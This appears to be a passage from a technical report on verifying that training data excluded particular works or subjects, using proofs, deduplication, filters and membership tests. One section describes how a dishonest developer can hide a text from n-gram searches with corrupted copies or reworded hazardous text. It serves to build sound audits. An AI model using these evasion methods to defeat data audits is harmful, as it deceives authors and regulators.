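Even if the training record is complete and produced the released weights, the developer still has to show that the record does not contain the novel. In the running example, the record holds 15 trillion tokens, or 7.5 billion chunks of 2,000 tokens, and the novel would fill 65 of those chunks.

The record takes up about 60 terabytes, so one machine reading a gigabyte per second could search it for a fixed string in about 17 hours. But a copy of the novel can differ from the original in many small ways, and the developer may not let the verifier read the record at all.

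### Proving that a chunk is missing

A non-membership proof shows cryptographically that an item is not in a committed set. The usual method resembles showing that a word is not in a dictionary by pointing to the two neighbouring entries it would have to stand between:

1. The developer hashes every chunk, sorts the 7.5 billion hashes and lines them up as the bottom row of a tree.
2. It hashes them together in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash remains at the top. It publishes this top hash as its commitment.
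3. The verifier asks about a chunk of the novel.
4. The developer reveals the entries just below and just above that chunk's hash, with the other hashes needed to recompute the path from each entry to the top.
5. The verifier recomputes the top hash along both paths and checks that the two entries are direct neighbours. If they are, a sorted tree has no room for the chunk.

Each level of the tree halves the number of hashes, so with 7.5 billion entries each path contains about 33 hashes. At 32 bytes per hash, the two paths total about 2 KB. Doubling the training data would add only one hash to each path.

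The proof assumes that the tree is sorted. Otherwise, a developer could put the novel's chunk in the wrong place and then truthfully show a gap where the chunk belonged. Somebody therefore has to check the order of the whole tree once, and an attested program that builds the tree could do this.

The bigger weakness is that changing one character changes the hash completely. Even a perfect copy can go undetected if the developer's chunks start at different points in the book from the verifier's. The verifier can avoid this problem by asking about every possible 2,000-token stretch of the novel. There are 128,001 of them, so the proofs would take up about 270 megabytes. But a copy with one misprint in every 2,000 tokens, roughly every five pages, would still go undetected.

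### Four altered copies of one sentence

Suppose the novel contains this sentence: "The ferry left at six, and Marta stood on the pier counting the lights until the fog took them." A looser search could compare sequences of three words. If $A$ is the set of such sequences in one text and $B$ the set in another, their overlap (the Jaccard similarity) is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

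The sentence has 19 words and therefore 17 three-word sequences. Changing "six" to "seven" changes three of them, so the two versions share 14 of 20 distinct sequences, an overlap of 0.70.

| Altered copy | Exact hash | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| THE FERRY LEFT AT SIX AND MARTA STOOD ON THE PIER COUNTING THE LIGHTS UNTIL THE FOG TOOK THEM | No match | 1.00, ignoring capitals and punctuation |
| The ferry left at seven, and Marta stood on the pier counting the lights until the fog took them. | No match | 0.70 |
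| At six o'clock the ferry departed. From the pier, Marta counted lights until they vanished in the fog. | No match | 0 |
| Le ferry partit à six heures, et Marta, debout sur la jetée, compta les lumières jusqu'à ce que le brouillard les avale. | No match | 0 |

Computing the overlap between every pair of documents in a large corpus would take far too long, so developers use a shortcut called MinHash. MinHash applies a hash function to every sequence in a document and keeps only the smallest result. Two documents have the same smallest result with a probability equal to their overlap, because every sequence in either document is equally likely to produce the smallest one. Repeating this with different hash functions gives each document a short signature.

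*SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which describes a collection of Somali web pages, uses 64 hash functions in 16 groups of four. The program flags two documents if all four results agree in at least one group. For an overlap of $s$, the probability of this is

$$P(s) = 1 - (1 - s^4)^{16}$$

By this formula, the program flags 99.98% of pairs with an overlap of 0.80 and 64% of pairs with an overlap of 0.50. (*SomaliWeb v1* gives 98.4% and 63.2%, which don't match its formula.) The program would flag the "six" and "seven" versions 98.8% of the time. But it then computes the exact overlap of each flagged pair and treats only pairs at 0.80 or above as duplicates, so it would miss the altered sentence.

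Finding paraphrases requires a search that compares meaning. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) keeps the word order but allows words to be replaced with similar ones, inserted or left out. It usually searches 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds, using an index of 21.6 terabytes. At that speed, looking up the whole novel ten tokens at a time would take about an hour. An index for the running example would be about 11 times larger.

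The loosest common method uses an embedding model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. This can catch a thorough paraphrase, or a translation if the model handles both languages. But Yoneda and colleagues note that it ignores word order and finds only rough similarity of topic, so other stories about ferries and fog might also match.

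Translation matters in practice because developers now produce it in bulk. As *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) points out, it removes the shared words but keeps the related meaning. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes a corpus of over a trillion tokens machine-translated into 36 languages. For a training experiment, its developers searched the English originals for test questions, which is much easier than searching 36 sets of translations. A developer can search for the novel in the same way if the record includes the translation program's input.

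### Measured miss rates and false alarms

A search can miss altered copies even when nobody is trying to hide them. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a corpus of nearly 300,000 Polish documents, meant to contain nothing written after 1918. Its developers removed near-duplicates with MinHash at a threshold of 0.80 and set aside 2,944 documents for testing. For 51 of these, at least 90% of the five-word sequences also appeared in the training data. Some were newspaper issues listed under two library numbers, with an overlap of about 0.75, and others were books scanned by two libraries. The developers eventually had to move 180 test documents back into the training data.

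Scanning errors alone can push a copy below the threshold. In a hand-checked sample from *Wieszcz-XIX*, about 4.7% of words were wrong. If a scan of the novel had this many errors, scattered independently, 87% of its three-word sequences would survive and its overlap with the clean text would be 0.76. A search with a threshold of 0.80 would miss the entire book. The 4.7% figure also covers only the readable passages. Nine of the 20 passages were too jumbled to correct, for instance because the software had interleaved two columns.

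Overlap also depends on what else is in the file. If the novel shares a file with nine others of the same length, the overlap is at most about 0.1, even for a perfect copy. A search for a known work should therefore measure containment, the share of the work's sequences that appear in the record. *Wieszcz-XIX* found its leftover duplicates this way.

Paraphrasing causes MinHash to miss far more matches than scanning errors do. *HaloMark* (2026), a watermarking proposal, tested a MinHash signature on 200 passages, using sequences of five characters. The signature still matched every passage after light edits that replaced up to about 10% of the tokens, but it missed 92% of the passages after paraphrasing.

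*Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025* (Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) compared programs for finding paragraphs that language models had paraphrased from one scientific article into another. The best program used embeddings, and the researchers also ran it on an older collection of plagiarized texts. *From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* (2026) tested Passim, a standard program for finding reused text, on the biblical borrowings in Augustine's *De Trinitate*.

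| Copied text | Search method | Missed | Wrong among flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs paraphrased by language models | Shared word sequences | 92% | 41% |
| Paragraphs paraphrased by language models | Embeddings | 18% | 42% |
| Older plagiarism collection | Embeddings | 55% | 29% |
| Biblical borrowings in Augustine | Passim, normal settings | 94% | 1% |
| Biblical borrowings in Augustine | Passim, tuned for this text | 56% | 50% |

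A developer that quotes the 18% miss rate for embeddings should therefore also say what kind of text it comes from. These programs also had an easier task than searching the training record, because they were given the two texts to compare.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched a much larger body of text, the public training data of the open model Olmo 3, for items that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. An embedding model picked out the most similar candidates, and a language model then judged a selection of them. The researchers also ran published filters on the duplicates they had confirmed. For one set of programming problems, the best filter removed 6.5% of the duplicates, and all the filters together removed 10.9%. For a second set, all the filters together removed 0.57%.

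These figures matter most to researchers who write exams. Many people independently write about the same standard programming problem, so a match in meaning doesn't show that anyone copied. A long passage from a novel is much less likely to match another text by accident.

A search by meaning also produces far more false alarms. In Spiesberger and colleagues' study, a hand-checked sample showed that the judge missed up to 30.4% of one type of duplicate and wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of pairs that were not duplicates. The researchers limited the judge to the most similar 0.1% of the data. In the running example, that would still leave 7.5 million chunks for each passage of the novel. If the judge wrongly flagged 5.5% of them, people would have to read about 410,000 chunks per passage. The researchers avoided this by judging at most 100 candidates per test question from each dataset, but a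 developer who stops there can't rule out matches further down the list.

Producing the embeddings takes comparatively little computation. Spiesberger and colleagues processed 260 gigabytes in about two days on eight GPUs. At that rate, the running example would need about 3,700 GPU-days, roughly 2% of the computation used to train the model.

Searches for shared sequences usually produce few enough false alarms to check by hand. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) reports that developers searched 159.6 million machine-written documents for test questions and confirmed 17 real cases. Another 190 matches with a reading test all proved false when inspected. One person could probably read that many documents in a few days.

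### Quotations, reviews and later editions

Most of a famous novel can be in the record even if no single file contains the whole book, because reviewers, teachers and fans quote it. A search can miss this if it examines each document separately rather than the record as a whole.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter that removes a training document if it contains at least 30% of the 13-token sequences in any test item. This is reasonable for exam questions, but a document could hold 29% of the novel, almost 38,000 tokens, and stay in the data. A hundred web pages with 1% each could together contain the whole book, each far below the limit. The filter can also miss short passages that have barely been changed. The ferry sentence has seven sequences of 13 words, and changing "six" to "seven" leaves only two of them intact, or 29%, which is below the threshold.

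*Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a search that takes the 50-character string starting at each word of a text and calculates what share of these strings appear anywhere in the corpus. It labels the text clean if the share is below 20%, dirty if it is at least 80%, and suspicious if it is in between. A copy of the ferry sentence with "seven" would still contain half of the original's strings, so this search would label the sentence suspicious, while the Beam filter would let the copy through.

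Some filters are designed to ignore quotations. The one in *MultiSynt/MT* removes a document only if the matching sequences occur fewer than ten times in the corpus, presumably because more frequent sequences tend to be stock phrases. The best-known lines of a famous novel would also occur more than ten times, so the filter would leave them in.

A developer could be open about quotations by reporting the share of the novel's sequences found anywhere in the record and the length of the longest unbroken match. For an obscure novel, the share might be close to zero, and the longest match might be a paragraph quoted in a review. For a famous one, the developer might have to admit that it trained the model on a large part of the book. A claim that the novel "was not used as a file" could still be true, but it would be much weaker than a claim that none of its text was in the data.

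Plot summaries contain almost none of the author's sentences, so a search for shared sequences of text won't flag them, while a search by meaning may flag every one. The right result depends on how heavily a text can be rewritten and still fall under the claim of exclusion.

Later editions and translations cause a different problem. *Wieszcz-XIX* relied partly on an online library's catalogue, which classifies works by literary period. After training, its developers found 90 documents that were certainly later than 1918. Seventy-nine were translations still in copyright, which the library publishes under free licences, and the other 11 were volumes of Proust in a translation from the 1930s. The catalogue described the original works but did not give translation dates. A list of excluded works therefore needs to name editions and translations as well as titles.

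### Why no fixed threshold is enough

Any rule based on shared sequences must set their length, $n$. In Liu and colleagues' retraining experiment, whether a text counted as absent depended heavily on this choice. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. The model with 1.6 billion weights could complete 151,598 sequences word for word. Before retraining it, they removed every stretch of training text that shared $n$ consecutive tokens with any of these sequences.

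The retrained model could still complete 40% of the sequences when the filter used $n = 50$, the full length of a sequence and so the narrowest definition of absence. The stricter filter, with $n = 5$, cut that share to about 1%. Liu and colleagues looked up a random selection of the sequences the model could still complete and found near-duplicates of every one in the original training data.

Setting $n$ at 5 is hardly practical for a novel. Any long book shares thousands of ordinary phrases such as "at the end of the" with unrelated web pages, so almost no record would count as free of the book.

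A dishonest developer can deliberately defeat searches that use larger values of $n$. Liu and colleagues took passages of about 250 tokens that were too recent for their models to have learned, including part of a newspaper article. They made 2,000 damaged copies of each passage and fine-tuned existing models on them. When about half the tokens in each copy were random, even a model with half a billion weights learned to complete a passage word for word. Randomly switching letters between upper and lower case also worked. Cutting the passage into short pieces mostly failed. For any $n$, a developer can place the random tokens so that no copy shares $n$ consecutive tokens with the original.

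A search that ignores capitals would catch one of these tricks, and a search that tolerates replaced words would probably catch the other. But a developer who knows the search rule in advance can design the data to get around it. The verifier should therefore choose the rule, or preferably several rules, after the developer has committed to the record.

Liu and colleagues trace the problem to information that enters during data preparation. Making damaged copies of a novel requires the original, so if the developer has logged the inputs to this step, an ordinary search of those inputs will find the novel.

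### When a sample is enough

If each check is expensive, a verifier may want to examine only part of the record. Suppose the excluded material occupies $k$ separate items and the verifier checks a randomly chosen fraction $f$ of all items. As with replayed steps, the chance of finding at least one is very close to

$$1 - (1 - f)^k$$

| How the excluded material is stored | $k$ | Share to check for a 95% chance |
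|---|---|---|
| One novel, as a single document | 1 | 95% of documents |
| One novel, as 65 scattered chunks | 65 | 4.5% of chunks |
| 200,000 novels, one document each | 200,000 | 0.0015% of documents |

For the scattered novel, 4.5% is about 340 million chunks. But the developer can choose how to store the text, so a verifier concerned about a single novel should search everything. So should a verifier concerned about one patient's file, which may fit in a single chunk. A sample is enough only for a large collection, such as a pirate library.

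These figures assume that the verifier recognizes the novel whenever it appears. If the search misses each copy independently with probability $m$, $f$ becomes $f(1 - m)$ in the formula. With the 18% miss rate for embeddings, the verifier would have to check 5.5% of the chunks for a 95% chance of finding the scattered novel. With the 92% miss rate for shared word sequences, it would have to check 56%. For a single document, even a full search with embeddings would succeed only 82% of the time. In practice the misses would not be independent, because someone who paraphrases a novel probably treats every page the same way.

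A full search for exact matches takes less than a day, so there is little reason to search only a sample. It makes more sense to scan the whole record with methods that need little compute, then have people or a language model check a sample of chunks to estimate how much those methods miss.

### Searching without revealing the text

Developers treat their training data as a trade secret, and the party asking for the search may need to keep its corpus confidential too. A published novel isn't confidential, but a hospital can't hand over patient files to find out whether a company already has them. The simplest solution is to give both texts to a trusted person, such as a court expert, or to an attested search program that outputs only the result. Cryptographers have tried to do the search without either.

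The sorted tree reveals a little about the training data, because anyone can use its neighbouring hashes to test guesses about what those chunks contain. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that prevents this. A function with a secret key determines where each item goes in the tree, and the developer can prove that the position is right without revealing the key. The entries are hashes mixed with random numbers, so nobody can check guesses against them.

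When Meiklejohn and colleagues tested existing software, committing to 100 million entries took 96 seconds, and each later proof took tens of microseconds. At that rate, committing to the 7.5 billion chunks in the running example would take about two hours, but the researchers ran out of memory beyond 100 million entries, so they would need to store the tree on disk. The developer also has to see the item being checked, so the method can be used for a published novel but not for a patient file.

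*PoT* (Proof of Training; Sun and Zhang, 2023) divides the work between a government and authors. The government first checks that the model came from the committed data, and then any author can ask whether a particular work is in that data. Sun and Zhang tested the author's query on a set of 50,000 small images. A proof that 1,000 images were absent took 7,163 hashes and 53 milliseconds to verify, and every answer was correct. They outlined the government's check in a few paragraphs and reported no tests of it.

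*Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) describes a more complete system. After someone asks a company to delete their data, the company proves that it updated the model correctly and that the person's record is no longer in the training set. The proof of absence took less than a second, but the proof of training took four and a half minutes for a very simple statistical model and 100 records, and 24 minutes for a neural network with four hidden units.

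Eisenhofer and colleagues give every record a unique identifier, and a proof of absence covers only the record with that identifier. The proof therefore still holds if the company adds the same data again under a new identifier. They consider this outside the scope of their work, since another user might honestly have submitted the same data. But a novelist who wants proof that a model wasn't trained on her book needs it to cover every copy.

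*Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026), a master's thesis from Delft, describes a check that keeps both sides' data private. For example, a bank might suspect that another company trained a model on stolen customer records. The bank commits to its records and the company commits to its training data. An auditor can then check each training example against the bank's records without learning what either contains. The check adds 20 KB and 4.5 milliseconds per example, however large the dataset is. For 7.5 billion chunks, this would take 150 terabytes and 13 months of computing on one machine, though many machines could share the work.

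Sharma built the system for simple models of credit risk. It has one serious gap. The proof of training and the comparison with the bank's records use separate commitments, and nothing yet forces the company to put the same data in both. The company could train on the stolen records and submit a dataset without them for comparison.

All these systems find only exact matches, so they miss a passage if a word has been changed or a figure rounded. In a position paper, Untila proposes a proof that no training document's similarity to a given text exceeds a chosen threshold. The design groups similar documents in advance so that the proof doesn't have to cover every comparison. Untila hasn't tested it, and even a working version would miss any match that its similarity measure failed to detect.

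Proofs that a model was trained on approved data are more developed, but they don't show that other data was excluded. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) links a language model to an authorized dataset with proofs that take less than a second to produce. The method is fast because it avoids proving every training step. A hospital could use it to show that a model was trained on its records, but not that the model was trained only on those records.

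### Open training data

If a developer publishes its training data, anyone can search it using their own definition of a match, and none of this cryptography is needed. The best-known example is the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo models, and outsiders have already found a mistake in their data. Spiesberger and colleagues discovered that at least 49.5% of the questions in ZebraLogic, a test of logic puzzles, appeared word for word in one of Olmo 3's training datasets. The Olmo developers had filtered their data to remove test questions and had reported the model's score on ZebraLogic. They have since corrected the error, which would probably have gone unnoticed if the data had been secret.

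Open data also allows stricter experiments. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment by Liu and colleagues on an Olmo model by removing 1,000 memorized sequences from its public data. Many of the memorized texts were software licences and other boilerplate. *Hubble* (2025) planted passages in a training set and indexed the whole set to determine exactly how many copies of them it contained. The researchers deleted documents that overlapped with the longer passages. Doing the same for very short test questions would have removed too many documents, so they dropped the questions that already appeared in the data.

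A novelist can search an open corpus herself, look at every match and decide whether a long quotation of her book in a review bothers her. She still has to trust that the developer trained only on the published data. Developers usually can't publish data that includes licensed books or private records, which is the data people most want to search.

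## Excluding a subject instead of a list of works: hazardous biology

The novelist can search an open corpus for passages from her book. A biosecurity official who wants a model trained on "no hazardous biology text" can't do the same, because nobody has a complete list of the papers, lecture notes and forum posts that could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. Experts would also disagree about whether many texts belong on such a list, since the same textbook chapter can help both a medical student and an attacker.

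The developer therefore needs a rule that separates hazardous documents from harmless ones, and a program that applies the rule. A mistake in either can make the claim of absence false.

Developers have drawn the line differently. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) started from a written description of harmful content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) adopted the scope of WMDP-Bio, an existing set of test questions about fairly harmless knowledge that stands in for dangerous knowledge. For labelled examples, they used the scientific papers that come with it, 24,453 on that knowledge and 66,360 on general biology. They say they did not try to settle where acceptable biology ends.

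Evo 2 is a model trained on genetic sequences instead of human language. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including all animals and plants, as Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) explain in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*. Biologists already used this category. Excluding it is nearly as good as excluding a list of works, because databases usually record which organism a sequence came from, a label that ordinary text lacks.

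With text, small choices greatly change the excluded corpus. O'Brien and colleagues built several filters for the same subject. The strictest removed 8.42% of about 410 million web documents and the most lenient removed 0.94%, a difference of roughly 31 million documents. Yet a developer using either filter could say that it had removed the hazardous biology.

### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose a corpus has 10 trillion tokens, and one token in 100,000 belongs to a hazardous text. The corpus then contains 100 million hazardous tokens. A filter that catches 95% of them leaves 5 million, as much text as 38 copies of the novel in the running example.

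A stricter filter would miss less hazardous text but remove more harmless text. If the 95% filter wrongly flags just 1% of the harmless text, it removes 100 billion harmless tokens along with 95 million hazardous ones, a ratio of more than 1,000 to 1. Much of the loss would probably be ordinary biology and medicine, which a developer wants its model to know, so even an honest developer has a reason to accept some misses.

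The figure of one in 100,000 is an assumption, and a real developer would struggle to replace it with a measurement. The obvious way to estimate how much hazardous text a corpus contains, counting what the filter flags, misses any kind of hazardous text the filter doesn't recognize.

### Measuring the miss rate

To measure the miss rate, the developer runs the filter on documents that experts have already labelled hazardous. If the filter misses a share $m$ of such documents, it catches all of $n$ independent examples with probability $(1-m)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest miss rate that is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a perfect result:

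$$(1-m)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A filter that catches 300 out of 300 examples therefore has a miss rate of at most about 1%. The table applies this to the 100 million hazardous tokens, assuming that the filter misses long and short documents equally often.

| Labelled examples, none missed | Upper limit on the miss rate | Hazardous tokens that could remain |
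|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 5,000,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1,000 |

The last column never reaches zero, however many examples there are. Even a perfect result on all 24,453 WMDP-Bio papers would allow for about 12,000 tokens, roughly the length of one or two research papers.

The limit also holds only for documents like the labelled ones. Suppose scientific papers make up 90% of the hazardous text and forum posts the other 10%, and the developer has labelled 3,000 papers but no posts. The filter catches every paper. Its miss rate on papers is then at most 0.1%, but its miss rate on posts could be anything up to 100%, so the limit for the whole corpus is

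$$0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 1 \approx 0.101$$

That is 10 million tokens, a hundred times what the table suggests. Labelling another million papers would hardly change it, but labelling 300 forum posts would cut it to about 0.2% if the filter caught them all.

Hazardous text is too rare for experts to check the filter by reading a random sample of the documents it let through, although this would avoid the problem of unlabelled kinds. If they read 30,000 documents and find nothing hazardous, the same formula shows that at most one in 10,000 is hazardous. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, that could be a billion hazardous tokens, ten times as many as the corpus held before filtering. It makes more sense to sample where misses are likely, such as among documents that scored just below the threshold, but the result then applies only to those documents.

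### How researchers tested their filters

The strictest filter in *Deep Ignorance* is a blocklist of 6,178 scientific terms. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract the terms from 15,231 of the labelled papers, and removed any document that contained at least two of the terms. A more lenient version has a small classifier score each flagged document from 0 to 1, and removes only those that score above a threshold. In the text selected for the last stage of training, a threshold of 0.5 removed 2.02% of documents and a threshold of 0.0105 removed 4.96%.

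Almost all of the original labels were on scientific papers, and the researchers worried that hazardous knowledge also appears in other forms. They had a model rewrite papers as lecture transcripts, exams and articles, and had another model label about 75,000 ordinary web pages. The blocklist caught 98.02% of the hazardous documents among the labelled papers and their rewritten versions. The remaining 1.98% would be about 2 million tokens in the example above.

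The web pages don't help estimate the miss rate, because the researchers had collected only pages that the blocklist had already flagged. The test therefore contains no information about hazardous web pages with fewer than two listed terms. Adding the 1,027 hazardous pages raised the share caught to 98.21%, which is what one would expect if the blocklist caught every one of them. The blocklist let through more than 91% of the web documents, and nobody knows how many of those were hazardous.

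False alarm rates measured on a test set don't carry over to a real corpus either. By the published figures, the blocklist flagged about four-fifths of the documents in the larger test set, which was full of biology, but only 8.42% of the web documents.

Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered harmless science questions, and a version without the usual refusals answered WMDP questions. The researchers compared classifiers by F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms in one number. The best classifier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions, scored 0.96. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled data, scored 0.94 and needed little enough compute to run on the whole corpus.

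An F1 score combines misses and false alarms, so a developer who publishes only that score hasn't disclosed the miss rate, which is needed to support a claim of absence. A score of 0.94 is compatible with no misses and some false alarms, or with no false alarms and a miss rate of 11%.

The ranking also failed on real documents. Chen and colleagues trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. Filtering with the small classifier alone lowered the model's score on harmful questions, but adding the top-ranked classifier as a second step raised the score slightly above the unfiltered model's. They suspect that real training documents differ too much from the generated ones. This is an example of the forum-post problem, where a filter can do very well on the kind of text that was labelled and poorly on the text it is meant to filter.

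They also read samples of flagged documents and found them correctly flagged, which is evidence about false alarms. To find misses, they would have had to read documents that the filter had not flagged.

### Missing text and missing ability

A biosecurity official cares about text mainly because of the abilities a model could gain from it, and so may want to skip the miss rate and test whether the filtered model still has them. The table shows scores with and without the exclusion. The biology and weapons questions had four possible answers, so guessing gives 25%.

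| Model | Test | Without exclusion | With exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance*, strictest filter | Biology questions, all answers shown | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| *Deep Ignorance*, strictest filter | Biology questions, each answer rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| Anthropic's filtered model | Questions on weapons-related knowledge | 33.7% | 30.8% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Exploiting real software flaws | 90.5% | 81.0% |

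For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. With the strictest filter, the model scored no better than guessing on one form of the test. On the other form, the filter removed only about 42% of the advantage over guessing, even though the researchers had dropped 405 items that other models could answer without seeing the question. Perhaps the model ruled out implausible answers, or worked some out from general biology. The filter lowered the average score on general tests only slightly, from 56.1% to 55.5%.

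These results also show that a chance-level test score doesn't prove that this material was absent from the training data. The model did no better than chance on the second test, even though some of the material probably stayed in the data, since the blocklist is known to miss about 2% of labelled papers.

Anthropic's filter cut the model's advantage over guessing on WMDP questions by a third, without a significant drop on harmless tests. The researchers had also used WMDP questions to build their harmful sample documents, so the result is better evidence about knowledge close to those questions than about the rest of the subject.

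Removing individual tokens instead of whole documents may work better. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in and found that a filtered model with 1.8 billion weights did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. The effect grew with model size. Anyone who bases a claim on such a filter has to state that the claim covers only the removed tokens, because the rest of each document stays in the training data.

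Evo 2 is the opposite case, because the rule for excluding data was clear but its effect on the model's ability is less certain. At first the model was poor at predicting how mutations affect the excluded viruses, as its developers intended. Wei and colleagues found that the exclusion held only in part. The model already contained some relevant information, and in some cases modest further training brought back much of what the exclusion had removed. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reached a similar conclusion for protein models, although restoring larger models took more computation.

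Filtering seems more durable in language models than in models trained on biological sequences. O'Brien and colleagues found their filter more than ten times harder to undo than the best methods for suppressing knowledge after training. One plausible reason for the difference is that living things share ancestors, so the sequences that remain in training carry information about those left out. A language model can't as easily infer a rare paper's findings from other papers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from few documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text.

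The filtered models could still use hazardous information that someone supplied with a question. A model that can search the web may therefore show an ability it did not get from its training data.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking is even harder to exclude, because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in its apps and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. Because anyone would then be able to download the model, Moonshot had removed material related to cyberattacks from its training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot had noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws, although nobody had set out to teach it that. The company traced the ability to security content in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the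 general coding tasks.

Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts, allowing a rare direct comparison at the scale of a leading model. On the company's test of exploiting real flaws, the uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. The exclusion removed about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3.

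A verifier cannot determine from the score of 81% how much hacking text the filter missed. If it missed a lot, the model could have learned from what was left, but a model that is very good at programming and can read source code might find most of the flaws even if the filter missed nothing. These explanations call for different remedies, and only a measured miss rate could help to distinguish them.

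Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it started with whatever Kimi K3 had learned about hacking. A claim that K3.1 Pro was never trained on cyberattack material would have to cover Kimi K3's training data too. Moonshot claims only that it removed such material from the later stages of training, which can be true whatever Kimi K3 was trained on.

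### Grading biological data by risk

Developers need not each define the subject themselves. In *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) propose Biosecurity Data Levels, which would sort biological datasets into five tiers by how much they could add to dangerous abilities in AI models. Axios reported in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that the proposal would govern the riskiest data much as hospitals and researchers handle sensitive health records, and that more than 100 researchers had endorsed it.

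Grading datasets would turn part of the subject back into a list. A developer could claim that it used no dataset above a certain level, and a verifier could look for those datasets by name and hash. If the data's owners recorded who received it, those records would be evidence that the developer does not control.

Grading data would leave some problems unsolved. Axios points out that nobody can recall high-risk data once it is on the open web, where a crawler could pick up an ungraded copy. The levels apply to datasets, so a developer would still need a filter for articles that describe the same findings. Somebody would also have to grade new data quickly. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) asks how the system would have worked in the first days of that outbreak, when researchers everywhere urgently needed data on a new virus. If a dataset's grade can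 change as experts learn more, a claim has to give the date of the grades it relies on.

### The claim a developer can support

A developer can give a full proof about a substitute for the hazardous corpus. Let $F(x)$ be the score that the filter gives document $x$, and let $\tau$ be the threshold. The substitute is everything the filter would reject:

$$C_F = \{x : F(x) \ge \tau\}$$

This corpus has an exact boundary, unlike "hazardous biology". The developer can build the filter into the gate, so that no document scoring $\tau$ or more reaches the update program, and a verifier can rerun the same filter on the committed record. One document at or above the threshold would refute the claim. In *Deep Ignorance*, building the filter and applying it to all the data took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model, so a rerun is practical.

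What remains uncertain is how much hazardous text lies outside $C_F$, and the developer can only report what it measured. An honest statement might read:

> We ran the version of the filter with this hash, at a threshold of 0.0105, on every document used in training. It missed none of 3,000 labelled hazardous papers that we had not used to build it, so its miss rate on such papers is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. We have not measured its miss rate on forum posts or non-English text.

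"Every document" has to include text that other models wrote and pages that tools returned during reinforcement learning. The statement should also specify how the filter handles long documents. O'Brien and colleagues split long documents into chunks and removed the whole document if any chunk scored too high. A verifier who split the documents differently would get different scores.

A dishonest developer could tune the filter to pass the test, or reword hazardous text until it scores below the threshold. The verifier should therefore bring its own labelled examples, covering as many kinds of text as it can find, and keep them secret until the developer has committed to the filter and the record. These examples are themselves sensitive. Only registered users can access the WMDP-Bio papers, and a collection of truly dangerous documents would need much tighter control. An attested program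 could run the filter on such a collection and report only how many documents of each kind the filter missed.

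## Testing the finished model

Many verifiers will never see a training record, because the developer kept none or refuses to share it. They can still test the model itself by asking it questions and, in some cases, measuring how well it predicts a text. No such test can be a full proof, since two different training histories can in principle produce the same weights. But a test can make one history much more likely than the other, by an amount that depends on how often it would have detected the novel if the developer had trained on it.

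### What a negative result is worth

Statisticians call this detection rate the test's power, $\beta$. Let $\alpha$ be the false alarm rate, and let $\pi$ be the probability, in the verifier's view before the test, that the developer trained the model on the novel. If the test finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

$$P(\text{trained} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{\pi(1-\beta)}{\pi(1-\beta) + (1-\pi)(1-\alpha)}$$

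A test that detects real exposure no more often than it raises false alarms leaves $\pi$ unchanged.

A membership test, which guesses whether a model was trained on a given text, can be strong for one kind of text and weak for another. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 such tests on the Olmo 2 models, whose training data is public. It matched the used and unused texts closely in vocabulary and, where possible, in date and quality. One of the best tests compares how well the model predicts a text with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink it. The table shows this test's scores on the model with 32 billion weights, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The conversion from scores to power assumes that the test's results follow bell curves of equal width and that the verifier accepts 5% false alarms.

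| Text | Score | Power | Probability of training after a negative result, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 0.99 | 95% | 5% |
| Web pages, papers and code from the main training run | 0.61 | 11% | 48% |

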